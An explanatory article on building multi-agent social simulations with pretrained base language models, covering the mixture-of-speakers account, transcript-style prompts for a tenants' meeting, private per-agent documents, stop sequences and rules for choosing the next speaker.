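# Running multi-agent social simulations on pretrained base language models

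## Base models, assistant-tuned models and simulated societies

Multi-agent social simulation is a way of studying groups by building one in software. Each simulated person, or agent, sees part of what the others do and responds to it, and the researcher watches what the group does over time. For decades, programmers wrote the rules for the agents' behavior by hand. With large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, a program now shows the model what an agent has seen, and the model writes what the agent says or does next instead.

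Most of this work uses models further trained to be helpful assistants. A smaller line of research uses base models, which lack that training, on the premise that a model trained on human writing in general simulates people better than one trained to assist them.

### From next-token prediction to the assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary typically holds between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026). In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) writes the model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. To produce text, a program draws a token from this distribution,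 adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

Pretraining sets those probabilities. It runs the network over a body of text, typically terabytes, and adjusts it so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* that this is the most expensive step in making a current model, and that the text includes a good deal of human dialogue. The result is a base model, which has no character of its own and has not been trained to follow instructions. If the text so far is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

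Assistant tuning comes after pretraining. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers first train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, which makes replies more probable if a learned scoring model rates them highly. Newer pipelines also reward chains of reasoning that reach correct answers. The result is an assistant-tuned model, also called an instruct or chat model, and by default it writes as a single helpful AI character, the assistant persona. Developers do this training in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, so the markers later cue the assistant persona. A base model has normally had no such training, and its input is just a document.

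Two settings matter for any simulation, the sampling temperature and the context window. Temperature, T, controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these stay the same at T = 1 but become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. Wanting simulated people to vary as much as real writers do is a reason to leave T at 1, and Moon and colleagues did so when generating their personas. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Text outside it has no effect on the next token unless the program puts it back.

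### The pattern that Generative Agents set

An agent society is a set of model-driven agents that read and respond to one another over many turns. The best-known early example is Smallville, a small town in a video game. Park, O'Brien and colleagues populated it with 25 agents in *Generative Agents* (2023), starting each from a one-paragraph description of its job, household and acquaintances. All of them ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT and therefore assistant-tuned.

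An agent's experiences soon outgrew the context window, so the researchers stored them in an external database called the memory stream. Before each action, the program scored every memory for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation, and added the highest-scoring ones to the prompt. It also periodically asked the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories, and stored these conclusions in the memory stream along with the agent's plans for the day.

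Park and colleagues ran the town for two game days. At the start, only one agent, Isabella, knew about the Valentine's Day party she intended to hold. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew, and five of the twelve she invited came. The number of agents who knew that another agent was running for mayor rose from one to eight. The share of possible pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. The researchers checked the agents' claims to have heard the news against their memory streams and found that none were made up.

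The agents were also oddly polite and agreeable. A wife ended a chat with her husband by telling him it had been good talking to him, as always. Other agents suggested ideas for Isabella's party that had little to do with her interests, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely turned one down. Over time, her stated interests moved toward theirs. Park and colleagues suspected that assistant tuning was the cause. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running the same town on a base model.

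Later simulations mostly kept the assistant-tuned model, largely for practical reasons. An architecture like Smallville's needs a model that follows instructions, such as rating a memory's poignancy with a number from 1 to 10. With an assistant-tuned model, the researcher can also create a character by describing it. Repeatability is another reason, since a base model's responses vary from one draw to the next unless the prompt specifies the speaker, listener and setting. Moon and colleagues consider this variability useful for simulating people but undesirable in an assistant.

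Availability has also favored assistant-tuned models. According to its *Deprecations* list, OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 base models in January 2024 and set September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for their successors, babbage-002 and davinci-002. The suggested replacements are assistant-tuned. Researchers who want a base model now generally use families with downloadable weights, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Kang argues that the field has come to equate language models with assistant-tuned models, and so has blamed language models in general for faults that assistant tuning introduced.

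### A mixture of speakers

The theoretical case for base models is that to predict the next line of a document well, a model has to infer what sort of person is writing, because authors differ and the training text rarely labels them.

Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten propositions from a single author, and trained a small neural network on them without author labels. By the fifth token of an article, the network's internal state revealed the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned to continue each article in keeping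 with its author, even though the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent. Human authors are far messier, so the experiment shows that the mechanism is possible but not how well it works in a large model.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula. Let c be the context, meaning the conversation so far, and let u be the next utterance. Let z be the state of the speaker: who they are, what they believe, how they feel, what they want. The text does not record z, so the probability of an utterance is an average over all the speakers who might be talking:

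p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

p(z | c) is the probability of speaker z given the context c, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that this speaker produces the utterance u in that context.

Suppose the document is the record of a town meeting about closing the library, and an unnamed resident is about to speak. The speaker can only be a retired librarian, a shopkeeper or a student, who would object to the closure with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 respectively. Based on the record so far, their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The probability that the next speech is an objection is then (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.46.

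The resident's first sentence can largely determine which person is speaking. Suppose the resident begins, "I worked the front desk there for thirty years," and the librarian is 40 times as likely as either of the others to say that. Multiplying the librarian's weight by 40 and rescaling gives 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03, and the chance of an objection rises to 0.85. If the resident had instead complained about the taxes on their shop, and the shopkeeper were 40 times as likely as either of the others to do so, the chance of an objection would have fallen to 0.21.

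In this example, assistant tuning adds a fourth speaker, the assistant persona, who nearly always speaks. It has a weight of 0.97 in every context and objects with probability 0.3, because it prefers to set out both sides. The three residents share the remaining 0.03 in the same proportions as before.

| The record so far | Librarian | Shopkeeper | Student | Chance of objection, base model | Chance of objection, assistant-tuned model |
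|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's question only | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Thirty years at the front desk | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Taxes on the shop | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The three middle columns give the residents' weights in the base model. The base model's answer ranges from 0.21 to 0.85 depending on the context, while the assistant-tuned model's answer barely changes. This illustrates Kang and colleagues' claim that after assistant tuning, the personality part of z is largely independent of the context c, which still affects things like goals.

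The example exaggerates in one respect: an assistant-tuned model told to play a shopkeeper will talk about taxes, because p(u | c, z) also depends on the context. On the mixture account, though, the model produces a shopkeeper as the assistant would portray one. How much that portrayal differs from a real shopkeeper is an empirical question.

The formula also explains why a base model run twice on the same context may describe people with incompatible histories. A context that gives only an age, a job and a hometown fits many people. Kang and colleagues argue that the experimenter has drawn two different people who both match the description, so the mismatch is not an error. To keep the person consistent, the experimenter narrows the context until it fits roughly one person, a step called binding, and keeps each newly revealed trait in the context from then on.

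### Whose voices

The speakers in the mixture are the people who wrote the training corpus, and they are not a representative sample of humanity. The derivation in Kang and colleagues relies on two approximations. First, training moves the model's distribution toward that of the corpus, but the two match only in an idealized limit of data and training. Second, the corpus distribution matches that of human utterances only if the corpus is representative, which Kang and colleagues do not claim. They list as an open question which groups pretraining over- or under-represents. Moon and colleagues therefore go further than the argument allows when they write that base models "exactly model" the voices of billions of users.

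There are other gaps. Andreas points out that automated processes produced some of the text, which therefore has no author in the relevant sense. Newer corpora also contain the output of AI assistants. Text records what people wrote about their actions, which can differ a good deal from what they did. Kang says only that the network's internal representations behave as if they tracked the speaker's state, and no one claims that the network literally computes the weights p(z | c).

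For simulated societies, the largest gap is the lack of evidence beyond single replies. Kang and colleagues tested their account by having models write one turn of an existing conversation. In a society, every reply becomes part of the context for the next one, so a slightly wrong voice early on can shift the weights for everyone who speaks later. The formula still applies at each step, but a good score on single replies does not guarantee that the hundredth turn will be realistic.

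### Two meanings of "base model"

Many simulation papers use "base model" to mean whichever model runs the agents, even if it has been assistant-tuned, which makes this literature harder to search. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) is a clear example. Roytburg and Ippolito ran 214 simulations of a social network in which different models powered different agents, to find out what determines how many comments an agent's posts attract. In networks of four models, the "base model" accounted for 31.7% of the variation and the assigned persona for 5.6%.

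All five models in the study are assistant-tuned, so the study does not show that base models in the pretraining sense have strong personalities of their own, which would be close to the opposite of what the mixture account predicts. The models acted by calling software tools through a chat interface, and each agent's instructions told it "You are", followed by a name. The "it" in gemma-4-31B-it, one of the five, stands for instruction-tuned. The others, such as Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, have no such suffix, so a model's name does not always show whether it is assistant-tuned, and the prompt format is a better guide.

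The study offers some support for the mixture account, with evidence from whole simulated societies. A simple classifier identified an agent's persona from a single post or comment 33% of the time, against 2.3% by chance, so the context does influence what an assistant-tuned model writes. The model itself had a stronger influence. When Roytburg and Ippolito took all the text that one model had written under one persona and looked for the closest match in style, the match was the same model under a different persona 92% of the time.

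Other uses of "base model" add to the confusion. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) uses the term for models before the paper's own fine-tuning. OpenAI applies it to the original GPT-3 models in one table and to gpt-5.4-mini, an assistant-tuned model, in another. The mixture account describes only base models in the strict sense, which have had no training after pretraining, and very few agent societies have run on those.

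The remaining questions are whether base models can sustain a society at all, given that they do not follow instructions and may change speaker from one line to the next, and, if so, what we can learn from their societies that we cannot learn from societies of assistants.

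## Writing the simulation as a transcript

An assistant-tuned model can take on a role from a sentence such as "You are Ana, a tenant." A base model continues the sentence as the start of a document. Documents that start this way include second-person fiction, role-playing games, drama exercises and language textbooks, so the next sentence is likely to be something like "Your landlord has stopped answering the phone." On the mixture account, the context suggests a speaker who is describing Ana's situation to her, rather than Ana as the next speaker.

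According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023), base models tend to respond to a question by repeating it, inventing further questions, adding background, or answering it incoherently or unhelpfully. Recent base models may do better, since pretraining text now includes chat logs and collections of prompts. But a model that answers because the text looks like a chat log will probably answer in an assistant's voice, which defeats the purpose of using a base model.

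Transcript prompting avoids the problem. The researcher writes the simulation as a document in which Ana and her neighbors are already talking, and stops where the next person would speak.

An informal pilot on the base version of Llama-3-8B gives weak evidence that a base model needs this kind of structure. The experimenter repeatedly fed the model's output back in under increasingly detailed headers, for about 20 iterations per condition, and used pattern matching to count language about roles and goals. Empty and one-token prompts produced nothing structured. When the header was "You are a helpful assistant.", the model repeated the sentence and then drifted into declarations such as "I will fire my entire staff." A single line of a user saying hello produced grammatical but meaningless fragments about cars and lawyers. The measure is crude because one of the patterns for goal-directed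 language matches any "I will", including the line about the staff. The pilot also used only one small, compressed model and never gave it a scene with several speakers. It suggests that very short prompts fail, but it does not test whether a full transcript works.

### Building the document

Here is a prompt for a meeting of four tenants, ready for a base model to continue:

```
HOLLIS COURT TENANTS' ASSOCIATION
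Transcript of general meeting, Tuesday, November 14, 2017
Laundry room, 48 Hollis Street. Recording starts 7:10 p.m.

Present: Ana Reyes (3B, chair), Ted Kowalczyk (1A),
Joyce Abbott (4C), Femi Oduya (2D)

REYES: Okay, it's ten past, I'm starting. Heat. Who's got it?
KOWALCZYK: Came on Sunday. Off again Monday.
ABBOTT: We've had nothing since the first. Nothing. I'm running
a space heater and I don't want to see that bill.
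REYES: Did you call it in?
ABBOTT: Twice.
ODUYA:
```

The first line of the heading identifies the group that is meeting, and the second gives the document type. The heading uses "Transcript" to make direct speech likely, including interruptions and unfinished sentences. Minutes summarize, so under the heading "Minutes" the text would probably continue in the third person, with Mr. Oduya reporting that his radiator was cold. The date helps keep later events out of the conversation, and the laundry room suggests an informal gathering of neighbors.

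The cast list narrows the set of speakers. Without it, a fifth tenant could easily turn up, as people do at real meetings. The list also makes Reyes the chair, so she is the one likely to move the meeting on.

The sample lines probably affect the output most, because they set how long people talk, how they punctuate and how angry they are. Kang and colleagues give an example from a Reddit thread about a video game, in which one player had been writing in lower case with few apostrophes. The base version of Mistral Small continued as that player with "Ty, maybe im just disappointed that im not better", although the prompt didn't describe the player's style.

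Because of the same sensitivity, the sample lines can easily bias a simulation by accident. If every tenant so far has complained, the next one probably will too. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) observed that models often repeat phrases from the prompt. When an unwanted completion kept appearing, the researchers used its wording less in the prompt.

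Speaker labels should keep the same form throughout. In the Reddit template that Kang and colleagues used for base models, the person who started the thread has a special label, and the prompt ends with the same label, with no instruction after it, when that person speaks next. The prompt should end at the colon, without a space. Most tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so a prompt that ends in a lone space is an unusual input. Given "ODUYA:", the model writes Oduya's line and then continues with everyone else's unless a stop sequence ends generation.

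Even details this small can change a result. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) simulated populations whose members read each other's posts and revised their opinions, and found that minor changes in wording and even whitespace affected the quality of the simulation. Their prompts were instructions, so the effect may be larger or smaller with transcripts. Still, it is a good reason to run the tenants' meeting under several headings and sets of sample lines before drawing conclusions.

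### The same tenants in a thread or a play

If Reyes takes the problem to an online forum instead, the document opens with a title, such as "No heat since the 1st, landlord not answering", and uses usernames as labels. Most of the people who reply will be strangers. They are likely to write at greater length than people talk, and to ask which city she lives in, cite the housing code, tell her to move out or make a joke. The forum format would suit a study of how people give advice online, but would be a poor choice for studying neighbors who have to share a laundry room afterward.

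A play script includes stage directions, so the model can write what people do as well as what they say. But a dramatist writes every line of a play, so the speeches will probably be better formed than real ones, and the scene will tend to build toward a confrontation or a revelation. The speakers in the mixture are then tenants as dramatists imagine them. For simulating people, it is usually better to use a kind of document that people produce during the activity under study.

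These are expectations about genre. The closest experiment varied the description of the setting but kept the format. In *Social Simulacra*, a forerunner of Smallville, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) built a tool that fills a planned Reddit community with invented members and threads, using the original davinci version of GPT-3, a base model. When the prompt was only "Write an original social media post:", GPT-3 mostly produced generic life updates and advertisements, so the researchers placed each comment inside a longer document. For a reply, the document began with a third-person description of the person replying, followed by a sentence identifying the thread as part of a forum with a particular purpose, and then the thread itself, with each name in square brackets and each comment inside HTML tags. The prompt ended just after a comment's opening tag, and the program stopped generation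 when GPT-3 wrote the closing tag.

To test realism, Park and colleagues recreated 50 communities that had started after GPT-3's release. They showed people pairs of short threads, one real and one generated, and asked which was real. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Source of the imitation thread | Error rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with the full prompt | 41% |
| GPT-3 without the personas | 34% |
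| Crowdworkers imitating the community | 32% |
| GPT-3 without the community description | 21% |

Removing the community description hurt the results more than removing the personas, partly because the description also includes the topic, and GPT-3 often went off topic without it. The experiment still supports spending at least as much effort on the setting as on the characters. It covers whole conversations, but only short ones, because the tool capped threads at about eight replies.

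### Earlier uses of the method

The same idea had already worked for single answers. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) described each of 2,107 survey respondents in a short first-person text for GPT-3 to finish. The text gave the person's politics, race, gender, income and age, and stopped where the person would list four words that describe a party's supporters. Human judges thought 61.2% of GPT-3's lists were written by people, compared with 61.7% of the lists that people had written.

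Even these simple completions continued past the list of words. One simulated Republican listed four words to describe Democrats and then explained at length why he was not a Democrat. Argyle and colleagues therefore extracted the words with regular expressions, which are patterns that match text of a given form, and corrected some cases by hand.

Lin and colleagues used the method to turn a base model into an assistant. Their prompt has a short preamble and three sample questions with answers. The answers follow the usual style of an assistant, with a friendly opening, a detailed list and a closing summary that includes a safety warning. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their assistant-tuned counterparts on 1,000 instructions.

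They also looked into why so little text is enough. They took answers written by the assistant-tuned version of Llama-2-7B and checked how the base version ranked each token, given the same preceding text. The assistant's token was the base version's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two versions differed most near the start of an answer, and mostly on words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember".

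These percentages overstate how alike the two models are, because the base model always had the assistant's own words to continue. In a simulation too, once a few words have established who is talking, the base model continues in that voice. Polite, well-organized sample lines can therefore make it write like an assistant, even though it has never had assistant tuning. Researchers run this risk when they let an assistant-tuned model draft the opening of the tenants' meeting.

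### One transcript or four

The tenants' meeting above uses a shared transcript. The model writes all four people's lines in one document, and the program adds each new line to the end. This format is simple and resembles the transcripts in the pretraining text, but it has nowhere to put information that only one person should know.

Suppose the landlord has privately offered Reyes a month's free rent to drop the complaint. If the document mentions the offer, the offer affects the probability of every later line, whoever is speaking. Abbott, who doesn't know about the offer, may ask Reyes whether she has heard from the landlord. If the document leaves the offer out, it cannot tempt Reyes.

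*Is this the real life?* (2024) compares two ways of simulating a conversation between people with private goals. In one, a single model knows everyone's goals and writes the whole dialogue. In the other, each agent knows only its own goals, as people do in daily life. According to the paper, much earlier work used the first method, and the paper's subtitle calls the success of such simulations misleading. A conversation can go suspiciously well when the model writing it already knows what everyone wants, which people in a negotiation, for example, spend most of their effort finding out.

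The alternative is to keep a separate document for each agent, holding only what that agent has seen and heard. A turn then works as follows:

1. The program takes the next speaker's document, which opens with that person's private material. For Reyes, this includes the landlord's letter.
2. It adds the speaker's label at the end, and the model writes a line.
3. It discards anything the model went on to write for other people. Those lines are only guesses, from Reyes's point of view, about what her neighbors will say.
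4. It copies the new line into the document of everyone who is in the room. If Kowalczyk has gone out to move his car, his document records that he left and came back, and nothing in between.

One set of model weights can serve all the agents. *Synergistic Simulations* (2024) ran three agents on a single copy of Mistral-7B-instruct, an assistant-tuned model, and distinguished them only by their message histories. In those histories, each agent's own lines carry the role "assistant". A plain-text document has no assistant role, so Reyes's lines can be labeled with just the name "Reyes".

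A private document has to read naturally too. Kang and colleagues had base models play travelers planning a trip, and put a list headed "User goals" above the conversation so far. A diary entry or a letter would do the same for the tenants.

Separate documents keep one agent's private information out of another agent's prompt, but an agent can still reveal it in conversation. In one of the travel dialogues, the other party opened by asking how the traveler was doing. The real person and the base model both said they were fine. The assistant-tuned model said the same, but added that it wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating, a preference from its private list. Across model families, the assistant-tuned versions expressed 2.8 to 6.6 of their private preferences per utterance, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. The real gap is probably smaller, because an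 automated annotator counted the preferences, and assistant-tuned models tended to copy the list's wording, which made theirs easier to spot. The result also comes from single replies in two-person dialogues, but it suggests that base models are less likely to reveal private information.

How much extra computation separate documents require depends on whether the program reprocesses old text. Suppose four tenants hold a meeting of 200 turns, each turn takes 40 tokens, everyone hears everything, and every document starts with 300 tokens. If the program reprocesses the speaker's whole document at every turn, both layouts require processing about 856,000 tokens. If it stores the model's earlier computations and processes only new text, the shared transcript takes 300 + (200 × 40) = 8,300 tokens. Separate documents take four times as many, 33,200, because the model processes each line once for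 each tenant.

In a large society, a separate document for each agent can work better than one shared transcript. A transcript of a whole town would soon overflow the context window, and most residents hear only a few of the others. Ju and colleagues note that each agent needs only the posts of its neighbors in the network, so a program can update many agents in parallel. They add that the computation a standard model needs grows with the square of the text's length, which favors many short documents over one long one.

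The *Social Simulacra* prompt takes a middle way, showing every speaker the whole thread but describing only the person about to reply. The same could work for Reyes if the program inserted the landlord's offer just before each of her turns and removed it afterward, keeping it out of Abbott's prompt. This method does not track who was in the room, so it suits public conversations in which people have private motives but have all heard the same things.

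### Actions and events

Besides talking, tenants leave the room, sign letters and withhold rent, and things happen to them. A base model produces only text, so a program has to write events into the document and work out from the model's text what people have done.

The program writes events into the transcript in the style of the document, for example "[7:24 p.m. Lights go out.]". It is best to keep facts that must not change, such as the heating fund's balance, in ordinary variables and print them when they matter. Otherwise the model may generate a different balance each time someone mentions it.

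Aher and colleagues divided the work this way in a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders a volunteer to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. The volunteer does not know that the shocks are fake and the victim is an actor. Each simulation is a record of one volunteer's actions. The program writes the voltage, the victim's responses and the experimenter's orders, and the model writes what the volunteer does. Of 100 simulated volunteers, 75 continued to the maximum shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40.

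The models in that study already had some training beyond pretraining, so its results are weak evidence about base models. Each run also had only one simulated subject in a scripted scene. But none of the steps depends on following instructions, so the procedure can also be used with base models.

Reading actions back from the transcript is harder. The agents in *Synergistic Simulations* returned each turn in JSON, a strict data format, with one field for the message and another for its recipient. A base model can imitate a file of such records, but one missing bracket or invented recipient is enough to break the program. A more robust method is to let the simulated people act in free text and have the model complete a short note afterward. In the Milgram simulation, a second prompt quoted what the volunteer had just done and ended with the opening words of an experimenter's note, "Mr. Wagner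 did". The program then compared the probabilities of two endings, "shock" and "not shock".

Written out, let s be the prompt and c₁ … cₖ the endings that the program accepts. The probability of ending i is

pᵢ = p(cᵢ | s) / Z, where Z = p(c₁ | s) + … + p(cₖ | s)

Z is the validity rate, the probability that the model produces one of the accepted endings. Suppose the tenants vote on withholding December's rent, and the transcript stops at "[Oduya votes". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 and "no" 0.28, then Z = 0.80, and dividing by Z gives the two answers probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. The program samples an answer with those probabilities and writes it into the transcript. Always choosing the more likely answer would turn a 65% chance into a certainty and make the tenants look more united than the model's predictions imply.

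This method requires access to token probabilities, which models with downloadable weights provide. It also requires some care when several words can express the same answer. When Argyle and colleagues measured how GPT-3 would complete "In 2016, I voted for", they added together the probabilities of "Donald", "Trump" and variants with different capitalization.

A low Z suggests that the model is predicting some other kind of text at that point. Aher and colleagues recommend rewording the prompt until Z is close to 1 before looking at any results, so that nobody picks the wording that gives the desired answer. For simulations that turn numbers into text and back, Ju and colleagues also suggest converting an opinion score into a post, converting the post straight back into a score, and comparing the two scores. Any difference comes from the conversion and not from the simulated people.

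The tense of the question may also matter. Kang and colleagues advise asking what a simulated person just did rather than what the person will do, because the model learns about actions only from written accounts. People usually give a fairly straightforward account of what they have done, but when they write about what they will do, they express an intention, a wish or a goal, and often do something else. A model trained on both kinds of text will therefore predict good intentions if the question is about the future.

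This is easy to fix in a simulation because the program controls the clock. The program starts a new transcript in early January and has Reyes ask who withheld the December rent, rather than having her ask in November who will. The prompt ends at "ODUYA:", and the answer becomes part of the record for later scenes.

The reasoning is plausible, but Kang and colleagues do not test it by comparing the two tenses. Argyle and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with the past-tense "I voted for", and its answers matched the reported votes of 85% to 89% of survey respondents in three presidential elections. They did not try "I will vote for" on the same people, so the tense may have had little to do with the result. People also misremember and flatter themselves when they describe what they did. If real tenants tend to exaggerate how firmly they stood up to a landlord, Oduya probably will too.

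## Deciding who speaks and where a turn ends

When a base model continues past Oduya's line and writes everyone else's, it is predicting correctly, because in real transcripts one person's line is nearly always followed by another's. Assistant tuning teaches a model to produce an end-of-turn marker when its reply is complete. A base model has normally learned only a marker for the end of a document, so the program has to end each turn.

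For the tenants' meeting, the control loop looks like this:

```
labels  = REYES, KOWALCZYK, ABBOTT, ODUYA
speaker = ODUYA

until the meeting ends:
    prompt = transcript + newline + speaker + ":"
    text   = sample(prompt,
                    stop at: newline + any label + ":",
                    limit: 150 tokens)
    line   = clean(text)
    if line is still empty after 3 tries:
        line = "[says nothing]"
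    add newline + speaker + ": " + line to transcript
    speaker = choose_next(transcript, labels)
```

Kang and colleagues used one pass through a loop like this to test individual replies. Generation stopped at any string that marked a new turn, such as a later "User:", a Reddit username marker or the end of a thread. They then removed leading labels, cut run-on replies back to the first utterance and discarded empty ones. In a simulated society, any mistake in these steps also stays in the transcript, where the model may imitate it.

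### Where stop sequences fail

The simplest stop sequence is a newline, which works if every speech fits on one line. It would fail on the tenants' transcript, because Abbott's complaint about her space heater wraps onto a second line. The model is likely to copy that layout, and the newline would then cut off the next long speech after its first line. It would also cut off a tenant who reads out a list of demands that runs over several lines. The researcher can either keep every sample speech on one line or, as in the loop above, stop only at a newline followed by a label.

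The newline in that longer stop sequence also matters, because a program that stopped at "REYES:" alone would end Abbott's turn at the first quoted label if she read aloud from the last meeting's transcript. The longer sequence still fails when the quoted passage starts on its own line. In forums, where people often quote one another, an explicit closing mark is safer, such as the HTML tag that ended each comment in *Social Simulacra*.

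If generation stops only at a fixed list of speaker labels, it won't stop when the model introduces someone new. When the model brings in the landlord with "MR. HOLLIS:", his words end up inside Oduya's turn. A pattern that matches any capitalized name and colon at the start of a line will match his label, but it will also match "NOTE:" and will miss "REYES (laughing):" unless it allows for parentheses. Counting how often invented people appear is useful, since a landlord who keeps turning up may mean that the scene should include one.

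Token boundaries cause less obvious errors. A tokenizer may split "REYES:" into three tokens, or merge the newline before it with the period that ends the previous sentence. A program that checks for particular tokens will miss some labels. It should search the decoded text instead and cut it at the start of the label.

Sometimes the model writes "ODUYA:" and then the next person's label, leaving Oduya's turn empty. In a social simulation, this may mean he had nothing to say, though discarding empty turns makes sense in a test of replies. Resampling until he speaks would make him more talkative than the model predicts, so the loop stops after three tries.

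The opposite fault is a monologue. Kowalczyk may talk about the boiler until he reaches the token limit, perhaps repeating himself. The limit cuts him off mid-sentence, and later speakers may imitate the unfinished sentence, so it is better to trim his speech to the last complete sentence. Because the model copies the length of earlier speeches, one overlong turn early on can make the rest of the conversation a series of monologues.

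### Rules for choosing the next speaker

A fixed order is the easiest rule to program. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had groups of two to 32 agents chat in a repeating cycle, and an agent with nothing to add could pass. They acknowledge that the cycle may limit agents' ability to interrupt or choose when to take part. In the tenants' meeting, Abbott could ask Oduya whether his heat is on, and two other people might speak before Oduya could answer.

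A random order has the same fault, and role-play software reduces it with extra rules. SillyTavern's *Group Chats*, the manual page for one such program, describes a "natural order" setting. The program first looks for characters' names in the last message and has those characters reply. Each of the others then replies with a probability called talkativeness, which is 50% by default. If no character is selected, the program picks one at random. With three unmentioned characters at the default setting, there is a one-in-eight chance that the talkativeness draw selects none of them, and the same chance that it selects all three.

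Choosing speakers by talkativeness is useful if the researcher knows how much each person really talks, but it doesn't account for the topic, so Kowalczyk is as likely to speak up about the bake sale as about the boiler. Matching names is also crude. It picks Ted after "Ted never answers his door", even though nobody has asked him anything, and it can't identify who should answer "What about you?"

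Conversation analysis, the sociological study of recorded talk, has a better account of how speakers are selected. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson described turn-taking with three rules. If the current speaker selects someone, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right and the obligation to speak next. If the current speaker selects nobody, anyone else may start. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue. A question and its answer form an adjacency pair, in which the first utterance calls for a particular kind of second one.

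In *Who Speaks Next?*, Nonomura and Mori (2024) implemented these rules and tested them on groups of four assistant-tuned agents playing a murder mystery game. After each line, GPT-4o checked whether the line opened an adjacency pair and, if so, whom it addressed. If it did, the addressed agent spoke next. Otherwise, the agents that wanted to speak rated the importance of what they had to say from 0 to 9, and the one with the highest rating spoke. For comparison, they also ran one version with only the ratings and another in which everyone spoke once per round in random order. They generated 50 ten-turn conversations with each version.

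With the full rules, a conversation typically contained about one utterance that GPT-4 classed as a breakdown, such as an ignored question. In the other two versions, the count ranged from one to eight. With the ratings alone, one agent could also monopolize the conversation. In one example, a character named Kozue took five turns in a row, asking questions without waiting for an answer.

This is good evidence for giving the next turn to whoever was just asked a question, at least in a game where the players mostly question one another. The rule would determine the next speaker less often in an ordinary meeting. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten recorded meetings of four-person design teams, in which 48% of utterances addressed the group and only 31% addressed one person.

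Another option is a moderator, a model that reads the conversation and names the next speaker. AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent software, has this feature. Nonomura and Mori report the objection that a moderator leaves individual agents no autonomy, and that agents should bid for the turn instead. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) have GPT-4 choose a speaking-order protocol rather than each speaker. It picks one of six to suit each scenario, such as a bail hearing or an auction.

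In a base-model society, the moderator would normally be the only assistant-tuned model. It writes none of the dialogue, but it may favor speakers who seem likely to be constructive, or give everyone an equal share of the turns. This could make the meeting more orderly than the base model alone would have made it.

### Reading the choice from the model's probabilities

A base model can choose the next speaker without a moderator, because the next label in a transcript is text it can predict. Suppose that after Abbott finishes speaking, the program adds a newline and finds that the model gives the label for Reyes a probability of 0.42, Kowalczyk 0.28 and Oduya 0.10. The remaining 0.20 covers all other continuations, such as a stage direction, an invented tenant or a new line from Abbott. As with the vote on the rent, the program divides the three probabilities by their sum, 0.80, to get 0.525,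 0.35 and 0.125, and draws the next speaker from this distribution.

Whether to leave out Abbott, the last speaker, depends on how the transcript divides turns. In the meetings that Fukuda and colleagues analyzed, the person who had just spoken also produced the next utterance 36% of the time. Many transcripts merge such utterances into one turn, so it makes sense to exclude the last speaker when simulating them. In a chat log, where people often send several messages in a row, Abbott's label should stay in.

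Most names take several tokens, so the probability of a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. "KOWALCZYK:" might consist of "K", "OWAL", "CZYK" and ":", with probabilities of 0.30, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99, which multiply to 0.28. The first token's probability alone, 0.30, is close enough here, but it would be badly wrong if another tenant's name also began with "K".

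Averaging over tokens, a common way to compare texts of different lengths, is a mistake here because it favors long names. Once a long name has begun, the rest of it is almost certain. The geometric mean for Kowalczyk's four tokens is 0.73. If Reyes's label has two tokens, its mean is 0.65, so Kowalczyk scores higher despite being less likely to speak.

A low temperature would silence the quiet people. At T = 0.5, Oduya drops from one turn in eight to about one in 26.

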